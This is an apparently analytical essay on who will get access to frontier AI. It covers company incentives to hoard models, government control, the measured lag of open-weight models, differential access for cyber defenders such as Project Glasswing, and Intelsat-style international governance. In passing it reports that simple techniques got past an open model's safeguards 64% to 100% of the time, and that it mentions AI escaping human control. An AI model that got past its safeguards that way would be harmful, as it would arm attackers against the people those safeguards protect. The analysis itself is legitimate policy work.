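Now suppose that each unit sold also costs the developer $4 million because rivals learn from the model. Selling to the highest-paying customer then nets only $16 million a unit, so the developer stops selling once a unit used for research is worth that much.

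Competition can make a developer more or less likely to sell, depending on whether the model's internal value comes from exclusivity. Suppose a rival launches an equally good model, so that selling no longer gives up much of an advantage, but no customer will pay more than $12 million a unit. If research is still worth $15 million a unit, the lower price gives the developer another reason to keep the model, and it sells nothing. If the $15 million depended on being the only company with such a model, as it would in trading, and the value falls to $9 million, the developer sells 30 units.

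Debt makes the developer sell more. With no rival and no cost to helping others, a developer whose research is worth $25 million a unit would prefer to sell nothing. But if it has $720 million of bills and no cash, it has to sell 40 units, at prices falling from $20 million to $16 million. Those units could have produced research worth $1 billion, so selling them leaves the developer $280 million worse off. It would do better to borrow the $720 million for a year, even at 35% interest, if anyone would lend on those terms.

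The example treats every unit of research as equally valuable, but the first experiments a company runs are probably worth more than the last. Gan assumes that halving research's share of compute slows research by only about 29%. With diminishing returns, a company would normally divide its compute between research and customers. It would stop selling altogether only if even its least useful experiments were worth more to it than its highest-paying customer would pay for the same compute.

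### Revenue as a reason to release

Real developers have very large costs. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts. Without sales, OpenAI would have had to raise another $13 billion from investors, with less evidence of demand to show them.

Anthropic is in a stronger position. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has raised $141 billion, still has $131 billion, and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. It also reported a net loss of about $80 billion, which Mowshowitz attributes to an accounting adjustment that followed a rise in the company's value. But Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on compute, about six times its cash. It could probably afford to stop selling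 for a while, but it could not pay for all that compute without customers or much more outside money.

A startup founder told Field and colleagues that secrecy is less likely than people think, because the labs have to keep raising money and showing revenue growth. Ten of the 25 researchers mentioned financial pressure as a reason for public release. *How the AI labs make profit maybe eventually* draws the opposite conclusion. It estimates that OpenAI or Anthropic could raise perhaps another $250 billion to $500 billion but probably not $1 trillion, and would then have to make money by using their models in-house. That could work for trading, which makes money quickly, but drugs take years to reach patients, so a company short of cash would still need ordinary customers in the meantime.

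But investors might also pay a company to hold back its strongest systems. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to rivals if this plan fails. An investor who believes this may prefer the company to use its chips for research, even if that reduces revenue.

So far, models as strong as the best announced ones have reached the market within about two months, though with safeguards. This counts against the idea that a company will hoard its best model as soon as it gets ahead. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also rejected hoarding in July 2026 and talked about putting the technology "in everyone's hands", according to Big Technology. The release record is less informative about a system that could do most AI research by itself, because using such a system internally could be many times more valuable. Outsiders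 also can't count models that nobody has announced.

### A military asset

Aschenbrenner expects the government to control the strongest systems for national security reasons, regardless of what companies find profitable. He argues that a lead of a few months in superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans, could decide a war, and that no government would leave such a weapon to a startup's chief executive. He also thinks private companies can't protect it from Chinese spies. One of his precedents is Boeing, which built bombers with the military, used the technology in the 707 airliner, and today can sell stealth fighters only to the government. He expects the state to reserve AI's military uses for itself in the same way, and civilian uses to reach the market later.

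The idea has some official support. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, named after the programme that built the atomic bomb. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) calls the current arrangement untenable and says the Chinese government has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab.

Hendrycks and colleagues think such a project would fail. Satellites would easily spot the site, and China would not wait quietly for the United States to dominate it or to lose control of the system. China could corrupt a training run, attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, or, in the extreme case, fire missiles. Building the data centre underground would take three to five times as long. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

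If they are right, no state can safely build a decisive system for itself alone. But they also want governments to track advanced chips and guard weights closely, so the public would still not gain access. A government can also control access without owning the developer. In *AI 2027*, the president adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract instead of nationalising the company. OpenBrain still keeps its best models for internal use, and America's closest allies get limited access months later.

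By December 2026 the US government had interrupted one release and delayed another, which is more intervention than most software companies are used to. The leading companies had not merged into the national project that Aschenbrenner predicted, though his forecast runs until 2028.

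## The case that capabilities will spread to everyone

Other people who study AI expect restrictions on a system to fail within months or a few years, because someone else will build and release one that is just as good. The hacking ability that led Anthropic to keep Mythos Preview from the public is a recent example. In June 2026, Anthropic expected other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Less than four months later, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that such models had arrived. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, could also build complete attacks on software without human help. Anyone could download it, and simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests.

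Two models can share an ability without being equally good at it, and Anthropic sells a competitor to GLM-5.3. Still, the episode fits the forecast well, because Anthropic's restriction gave defenders a head start of some months before a similar ability became available for free.

### Why a lead is hard to keep

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to earlier general technologies such as electricity. They expect it to change the economy over decades, as firms and institutions slowly learn to use it. They doubt that governments can make AI safe by limiting who has it. The knowledge needed to build models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so rules would restrict only the people who obey them. They favour defences that work no matter who has the technology. If they are right that adoption will be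 slow, a lead of a few months is worth much less than Aschenbrenner thinks.

Competitors learn a lot just from seeing that something works. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which one lab makes an advance and sells it, and others work out what changed and reproduce it. OpenAI released o1-preview, which reasoned at length before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model of the same kind, the following January.

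Staff also spread ideas between labs. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, writes that people in Silicon Valley accept that employees will discuss technical secrets with friends at other labs. Chinese labs go further and deliberately build on each other's work. Lambert, who develops open models himself, thinks this gives them an advantage that American companies can't do much to match.

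A company that is behind also has good reasons to publish. Few customers will pay for the second-best closed model, but many will try a free one. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese publication 36Kr in 2024 that keeping a model closed protects a company from competitors only temporarily. Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, publishes its own open-weight models, and everyone who runs a downloaded model needs hardware. Governments may want open models too. Lambert expects every wealthy country to want some AI of its own and thinks open models are probably the only realistic way to start.

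An ability stays restricted only if every capable developer declines to publish it. That is hard to count on with a dozen serious developers in two rival countries.

### The falling cost of a given ability

A newcomer can reach the leader's earlier level on a smaller budget because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing, which is known as algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

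Suppose a company spends $1 billion on the computing to train a model that can do some valuable job. If the cost of training an equally good model falls by a factor of six each year, a newcomer could do it for $167 million after one year, $28 million after two and $4.6 million after three. The estimate of six is uncertain, but even a factor of three would bring the cost down to $37 million after three years. These figures leave out salaries, data and failed experiments. They also assume that the newcomer learns the better methods, some of which the leading companies keep secret.

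Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown reply in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that better methods also help the leader. They distinguish an access effect, in which more people can afford a given ability, from a performance effect, in which everyone gets more from the same hardware. In the example, a leader that still spends $1 billion in the third year gets what would have cost $216 billion with the old methods. The newcomer with $4.6 million gets what the leader had three years earlier. Old abilities therefore spread while the biggest spenders still reach new ones first.

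How much the leader gains from having a better model depends on the job. Once a cheap model keeps a shop's accounts without mistakes, the shopkeeper has little use for a better one. But in a contest, having the second-best model can still mean losing. A bank whose model finds 90% of the flaws in its software can still be robbed if a thief's model finds the rest.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how far behind China should be. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If compute were all that mattered, and Chinese labs learned every new method immediately, a seventh of the compute would put them about 13 months behind at a sixfold yearly gain. The measured lag is mostly shorter. National totals are a poor guide to how much compute any one lab uses for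 a model, but Lambert is also surprised that open models have stayed so close to those of companies with far more resources.

### The measured lag

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the date when closed models were last at an open model's level on a set of tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one general index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) mixes public tests with some that it keeps private. Two measurements cover only hacking skills. One is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and the other is in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for Epoch AI. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a general index from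 the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average for January to May | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, several leading models on the day of release | Roughly 2 to 6 months |

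Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier, while CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. On a public set of competition math problems, V4 Pro scored 97% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 92%. But on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 60%. When every good model scores above 90%, a test can't show much difference between them. Developers can also train their models on tasks that resemble a public test, which raises the score more than it improves the model.

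A comparison across 17 benchmarks in 2026 found the same pattern, with open models about 8 to 10 months behind on benchmarks with private questions and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The private figure could be a little too high, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, where the models sometimes perform slightly worse than on the developer's own.

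The lag also depends on the day it is measured. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was, by Raschka's count, 64 days behind the first closed model with the same score. No better open model came out in the next 29 days, so by 3 December the lag was 93 days. Measuring on release day therefore gives the shortest lag. Epoch AI instead calculates the lag for every day and takes the average.

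However, Epoch AI is generous in deciding when an open model has caught up. Its scores have margins of error, and it counts an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed model is clearly better. It recalculates both scores many times from resampled test results, and the open model has to score higher in only 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the lag would be six months instead of four.

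Open models seem to be further behind on long tasks than on short ones. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking problems as the best models from four months earlier. But in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence, because it had few such networks and a model may get stuck for lack of either a hacking skill or the ability to keep to a long plan. Open models are also weak at spatial reasoning. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found them about seven months behind on questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

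All these measurements compare open models with closed models that outsiders could test, so they miss any lead a company has in private.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

Whether open models appear to be catching up with closed ones depends heavily on the starting date. *How far behind is open-source AI?* charts the lag on one general index and shows it falling from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months in 2026. The comparison across 17 benchmarks found that the lag was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since. DeepSeek released V3, which only matched a much older closed model, in December 2024, and the far stronger R1 a month later. The two sources also use different tests, but the lag is likely to appear to shrink when measured from V3 and to grow when measured from R1.

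Cloutier and colleagues found the largest improvement. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. Open models took 8.5 months in the second era, which began with o1-preview, and 4.8 months in the third, which began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Each time was about half the one before. The trend rests on only three data points, however, and by the time an open model matches the first model of an era, the closed developers have released better ones. Cloutier and colleagues also still prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, may score higher on their own tests.

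*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) got the date in its title by extending the trend in one index until open models' lag behind the frontier reached zero. Dborin didn't take the result seriously, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka found that the best open model was about three months behind.

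Open models seem to have trailed the best closed models by a steady lag of roughly half a year. Lambert expects the lag to stay at 6 to 9 months. In July AISI could not tell whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April, but by December one open model apparently had. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to approved users in June, and Moonshot published its model's weights about five months later.

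For members of the public, the practical lag can be even shorter. When government testers compare models, they usually switch off the closed models' filters to measure full capability, but the public gets those models with the filters on. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the open model never refused to help in ten exercises on building attacks. If Fable 5 blocks someone's request, they might therefore get more help from a weaker model they can download.

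### Copying from stronger models

Critics of this forecast argue that open developers keep up partly by distillation, which is training on a stronger model's answers, and would fall behind if they lost access to the leading developers' models. Distillation saves a lab much of the work of finding out what good answers look like.

After Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distillation in February 2026, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The article suggests that test results for Moonshot's Kimi K3 support him. In July the model ranked first in one comparison of website coding, but it was much worse at hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average,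 while the best American models reached step 28.5. It also never gained full control of a target in 41 exercises on attacking a web browser's code, whereas the best American models did so in 20 on average.

A distilled model might well have such a profile, since the leaders' filters block many answers about hacking and a copier could not collect them. But a model whose developer put more effort into coding than into hacking might have the same profile, so the results are weak evidence of copying. The later Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, which very few people outside Anthropic could use, and this makes it harder to believe that Moonshot depends on distillation for hacking skill.

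Lambert thinks distillation probably explains much of how open models keep up, but that it is becoming less important. Developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it did. This requires good tasks and a lot of compute, and another model's answers help less.

The dispute matters for AGI because rivals cannot distil a model they cannot query. So far the leading companies have sold access to most of their best models, which has let competitors study them. If a company kept an AGI entirely to itself, rivals would have to rebuild it from published research, leaks and whatever they could infer from the company's products. They might still manage it, but it could take them longer than the lags measured so far, which come from a more open market.

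### Sacks and the race with China

David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, argued in June 2026 that the United States could lose its lead if it restricted American models. The government had by then forced Fable 5 offline and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. A year earlier, Trump had said the way to win the AI race was to favour innovation. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," Sacks wrote, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*.

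The worry is that the US government can slow American companies but not Chinese ones. If customers who lose access to an American model switch to a Chinese one, the restriction does little to limit who has the capability. American companies also lose the revenue that would have paid for their next models.

Events that month and the next seemed to support Sacks. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the government acted against Fable 5. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 could match models like Opus 4.8 at working independently. A month later Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which upset American estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

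More careful testing showed a larger American lead. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old. Z.ai had ranked the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private programming test. Someone who lost access to Fable 5 in June therefore couldn't download an equal replacement. Access also returned after 19 days, a short time compared with a lead of several months. Sacks's argument is stronger against a restriction that lasts half a year, or against repeated interruptions that make customers unwilling to rely on American suppliers.

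Many developers already use Chinese models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose. Its figures exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so open models probably have a smaller share of the whole market. In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, and many used both. However, open models reached finished products less often than closed ones, with a gap of 12 percentage points, which Mozilla attributes to a lack of good tools for running them.

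Low prices are a large part of what attracts users to models behind the frontier. On hacking problems that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could both reliably solve, AISI paid $12.50 per problem with Opus and $0.28 with DeepSeek. According to Mozilla, the lowest price for using a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months. Users may not care that a better model exists if an older one can do their work well.

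Small open models improve quickly too. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year.

### Whether open developers will keep publishing

The forecast depends on at least one strong developer continuing to release its weights, and some have stopped releasing those of their best models. Meta's Llama models were once the leading open models, but in April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which outsiders could use only through Meta's service, according to Epoch AI's data. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but kept the larger Qwen3-Max closed.

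Commercial pressure could push others the same way. Investors valued Z.ai at $65 billion in July 2026, according to CAISI, although its revenue in 2025 was only $105 million. A company in that position may eventually have to charge for its best work. Moonshot already sells access to its new models before it publishes them. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and released the weights in November. A company that caught up with the leaders would have even more reason to wait, because it would have something customers could not get elsewhere.

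New companies have also begun releasing open models. Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December, and it became the best American open model by Raschka's measure, about six months behind the best closed models. Amazon can earn money from a free model by renting customers the computers to run it.

Governments could also stop companies from publishing model weights. According to Mozilla, officials in Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Chinese leaders have so far let their companies publish weights. But if they came to see a model as a decisive military asset, they would have the same reasons to keep it to themselves that Aschenbrenner expects will persuade the American government.

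## Early access for defenders and shared control by agreement

Several proposals fall between keeping the strongest systems for a few and letting everyone have them. Some people accept that dangerous abilities will spread and want to use the time before they do to prepare. Others want several countries to decide, under agreed rules, who may use AGI and who profits from it.

### Using the delay

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that AI could soon help terrorists attack a power grid or make a biological weapon. She disagrees with their remedy of keeping such systems from malicious users indefinitely, because a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

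She imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. At first, inspectors would only have to watch the big enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. She expects permanent controls on AI to become more invasive and less effective in the same way.

Toner calls the time available to prepare an "adaptation buffer". It starts when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and ends when the ability is widely available. If testers realise in January that models will soon be able to help a novice make a pathogen, and open models can do it the following January, the buffer is 12 months. Realising it three months earlier or delaying the open models by three months would extend the buffer to 15 months.

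Much of the preparation does not involve AI. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and plan how to restore services after a large cyberattack. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues made a similar case earlier in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), arguing that controlling who has AI becomes less feasible as more developers build it, and that the controls also block beneficial uses.

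Toner doesn't promise that this will work. Several threats could arrive at once, or someone could discover a technique that makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without warning. Her argument covers only misuse by people, and she is less hopeful about adapting to AI that escapes human control. AGI might be harder to prepare for than a single ability such as hacking, since it would have many abilities at once.

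### Choosing who gets access first

*Asymmetry by Design*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes using such a delay in cybersecurity through "differential access", which means shaping access to AI so that defenders gain more than attackers. Developers would promote access to low-risk abilities, for example by publishing a model or helping defenders pay for it. They would manage access to riskier abilities by giving more access to users they have vetted. They would deny access to the most dangerous abilities by default, with exceptions for a few defenders.

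IAPS rates skill on a scale from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). A hypothetical model might score 2 for spotting intruders on a network and 5 for finding and exploiting software flaws. The developer would go by the higher score, which corresponds to a moderately resourced state, and so deny access by default.

It then picks a goal, such as fixing flaws in widely used free software, and looks for defenders who are important and can use the model securely. A company that makes operating systems meets both conditions. A small hospital is important but might have nobody who can run the model or protect the login from thieves. The hospital would probably gain more if access went to a security company that serves many hospitals.

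Suppose the developer now adds filters that limit strangers to level 3 help. It can sell that version to the public and manage access to the rest. It might let a vetted researcher write code that demonstrates a flaw but not plan an attack on a particular target. If a rival later publishes an equally good model, attackers will have the ability anyway, so the developer may do best to promote its own model to as many defenders as possible. Anthropic took the earlier steps in 2026, first giving about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview and later releasing Fable 5 to the public.

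Developers or regulators could use the same kind of score to decide whether to allow the release of a model's weights. Toh and Jain propose a simple version of this, with open weights for teaching and identity checks for frontier models. But a capability score is only a rough substitute for risk, which also depends on how much an attack costs and how well defended the targets are. IAPS recommends the score because risk itself is hard to measure.

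The score can also become outdated. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic got existing models to carry out multistep attacks they had previously failed at by changing only the software around them. A developer that publishes weights can't add safeguards after such a discovery, so it should publish only models that would still be acceptable if someone improved them.

If a developer may publish anything no more dangerous than what people can already download, the least cautious of the capable developers sets the standard for all the others.

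### What the defenders found and fixed

Anthropic's Project Glasswing was a large test of early access for defenders. Within a month, most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

By October, Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws that its partners found between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic had found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software, which is free, shared code that volunteers often maintain. More than 33,000 of all these flaws were of high or critical severity. The count relies on a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least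 five times higher.

Outsiders can check only the open-source work, which accounts for about 4% of the verified flaws. Anthropic's results there are much weaker. By early June, maintainers had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported to them (6%), according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). By 2 November, they had fixed 629 of 5,087 (12%).

In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counted only 217 fixes among 37,966 findings, and just 15 new fixes in two months. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains most of the difference between 217 and 629. VulnCheck counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas the figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch.

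By the broader measure, maintainers had made about 208 new fixes by November, far more than 15. An earlier VulnCheck article, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), gives Anthropic's previous total as 421. The comparison with 37,966 is also unfair, because that number includes every crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone checked it (Anthropic, 2026).

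Other criticisms are better supported. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%, according to Garrity. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner because the reports did not describe real vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as low severity and had not yet assessed the other nine. A false alarm has little effect on Anthropic, but a volunteer has to spend hours ruling it out.

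VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it could credit to Anthropic, and concluded that the danger was exaggerated. However, Anthropic normally gives maintainers time to release a patch before publishing the details, so attackers would also exploit few of the flaws if the programme were successful.

The work was slow mainly because people had to do so much of it. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. A stronger model does little for a project with nobody to review its findings. Companies that fix their own code are faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched in seven months after reports from Anthropic.

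All these figures count patches that developers have written. A patch protects nobody until users install it, and Anthropic acknowledges that this often takes a long time. The published totals therefore don't measure how much safer the software in use has become.

### The June forecast

Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would catch up with Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. By December at least three companies had comparable models: OpenAI, Z.ai and Moonshot. People may disagree about whether three is "many", but the outcome Anthropic feared most, a comparable model without effective safeguards, came with GLM-5.3 at least two months before the earliest forecast date. Defenders had a head start of less than six months from the launch of Glasswing on 7 April.

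At the last count before GLM-5.3 appeared, open-source maintainers had patched 421 of the flaws Anthropic had reported. In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The head start seems to have helped large companies with their own security teams much more than volunteers. It might have achieved more if someone had paid for reviewers before the reports started arriving.

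### Defenders who were left out

Ee and Kraprayoon, who had helped to develop the idea of differential access, call Glasswing a useful start in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026) but criticise its choice of partners, because the first members were mostly large American firms. Hospitals, water utilities and port authorities often run old systems and can't compete with banks for security staff. They used to be fairly safe because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets, but AI could make it cheap to attack all of them.

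Early access alone would not be enough for a hospital. Ee and Kraprayoon want a government programme like Operation Warp Speed, which sped up the development of Covid-19 vaccines in the United States. The programme would decide which organisations need help first, pay for tools that work in a real hospital or waterworks, and send engineers to install them. One American programme is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems.

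They also warn about delays that end before people have prepared. China kept Covid-19 out for about two years, but its vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA vaccines and many vulnerable old people had not taken them. When the restrictions ended, a wave of deaths followed.

Anthropic has since found ways to help more defenders. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service in which Mythos 5 scans business customers' own code and shows them only a list of flaws and suggested patches. An attacker who can't talk to the model has much less chance of steering it. The company also offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software.

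In October Anthropic divided its programme for vetted security teams into three tiers, described in its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Defence teams can analyse malware and confirm flaws, teams authorised to attack a client's systems as a test get more freedom, and a few organisations that test safety systems face the fewest safeguards. In a trial of 50 tasks with Opus 5.5, the safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 for the defence tier and none for the testers, who completed 34.

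These changes help organisations that already have someone to read the results. The hospital would still need a person to install the patches and make sure they didn't break anything.

### An Intelsat for AGI

In all these schemes, one company still decides who gets access, sometimes together with its government. Forethought, a research organisation, has proposed that a group of countries share control of AGI through a joint project modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite system.

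Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries agreed in 1964 to own the Intelsat satellites together. They paid for the system, used it and shared the returns. Votes depended on how much each country used the system, so the United States began with 60.1%. Important decisions needed another 12.5% from other countries. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. An American company ran the system and hired contractors to build it.

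Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The United States had secured a quick agreement on its own terms by promising to negotiate again later. Under the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, the United States could hold no more than 40% of the votes, and the American company was to give up management.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this design. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI. All members would agree not to train any model with more than 10^27 operations outside the project without its approval. If training efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, then in two years a run just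 under that limit would produce a model that now takes 36 times as much computing to train, so the project would have to keep lowering the limit.

If technically possible, the founders would encrypt the weights, divide them into parts and each hold some. Unlocking the weights would require the consent of two thirds of the founders. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, with switches the founders could use to shut them down.

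The project would decide which models to offer to outsiders. Countries that did not join could still buy restricted access, as long as they trained no frontier models of their own. Countries that broke this condition would lose access and could not trade AI products with the rest.

The United States would get 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Other countries and companies could buy 23%, and the last 10% would go to all countries that follow the rules, half split equally and half by population. If the project paid out a profit of $1 trillion and 190 countries qualified, each would get about $260 million from that 10%, plus about $6 per inhabitant. The equal part would come to about $26,000 per person in a country of 10,000 people and about 18 cents per person in India.

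With 52% of the shares, the United States could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or publish its weights, would need two thirds of the votes. Companies would get no votes, so if they bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 shares, or 67.5%, and could make major decisions alone too. If every share carried a vote, the United States and all eight other founders would together have 67%, barely enough for a major decision.

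Forethought's outline guards against this by also requiring two thirds of the founders to agree, which means at least five besides the United States. This condition is probably the most important part of the plan for the allies, but the draft treaty attached to the outline omits it.

Forethought deliberately kept the allies' influence small. According to *Forethought series*, a summary of its research, the project is more feasible and less bureaucratic if the United States makes the daily decisions.

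### CERN, windfalls and guaranteed access

Others propose a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's member states pay for machines that few of them could afford alone, and its scientists publish what they find. An AI laboratory like this could pool money, staff and computing power. If it also published its models, anyone with the hardware could use them, and the benefits would spread widely. Publishing models could work well for medical research or AI safety research, but it would make little sense for a system that could help someone build a weapon.

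A closed laboratory would keep the weights, and its member states would decide who could use them. This arrangement would be much like Forethought's project without the investors. Forethought prefers the Intelsat model to CERN's because it expects people to use AGI mainly for commerce, while CERN is a model for science.

The Windfall Clause, under which companies promise to donate part of any enormous profits, leaves both the weights and the decisions about access with the company. If the world economy produced $120 trillion a year and the promise applied to profits above 1% of that, the threshold would be $1.2 trillion. A company that made $2 trillion in profit and had promised 20% of the excess (an invented rate) would owe $160 billion, about $20 for every person on Earth. The threshold is high, since OpenAI's 2025 revenue was about a hundredth of it.

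Such a promise costs little to make today but could be very expensive to keep, so a company that became rich would have a strong reason to try to avoid paying. It could also owe nothing for years if it spent all its income on new data centres. A company could instead sell shares to investors in many countries, who would then be entitled to part of the profits.

Allied governments could ask for guaranteed access to the best models. In June 2026, the American directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off allies along with everyone else, and allied governments had no agreement to appeal to. A treaty could promise them the same access as American agencies. But if the weights stay in the United States, the allies would still depend on the American government to keep its word. Keeping a copy on their own territory would make their access more secure, but it would also give thieves another place to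 steal the weights from.

Outside researchers need access for a different reason, which is that without their tests people would have only the developer's account. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and complains that Anthropic asks people to trust it. The UK's AI Security Institute did have access, and found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. That result is some evidence against Schneier's view, although completing an attack is not quite the same as finding flaws.

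Anthropic lets outsiders check a little without using the model. When it records a flaw, it publishes a code computed from the confidential report. Nobody can reconstruct the report from the code, but once the report is public, anyone can use the code to check whether Anthropic has changed it. Outsiders can't tell from the code whether the flaw was serious or whether another model would have found it too.

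A rule could give qualified researchers the right to query a model while the developer keeps the weights. This would be safer than Meta's early scheme for LLaMA, which gave researchers the weights and soon led to a leak. The public would benefit from what the researchers published. The rule would have to stop developers from rejecting applicants who might embarrass them.

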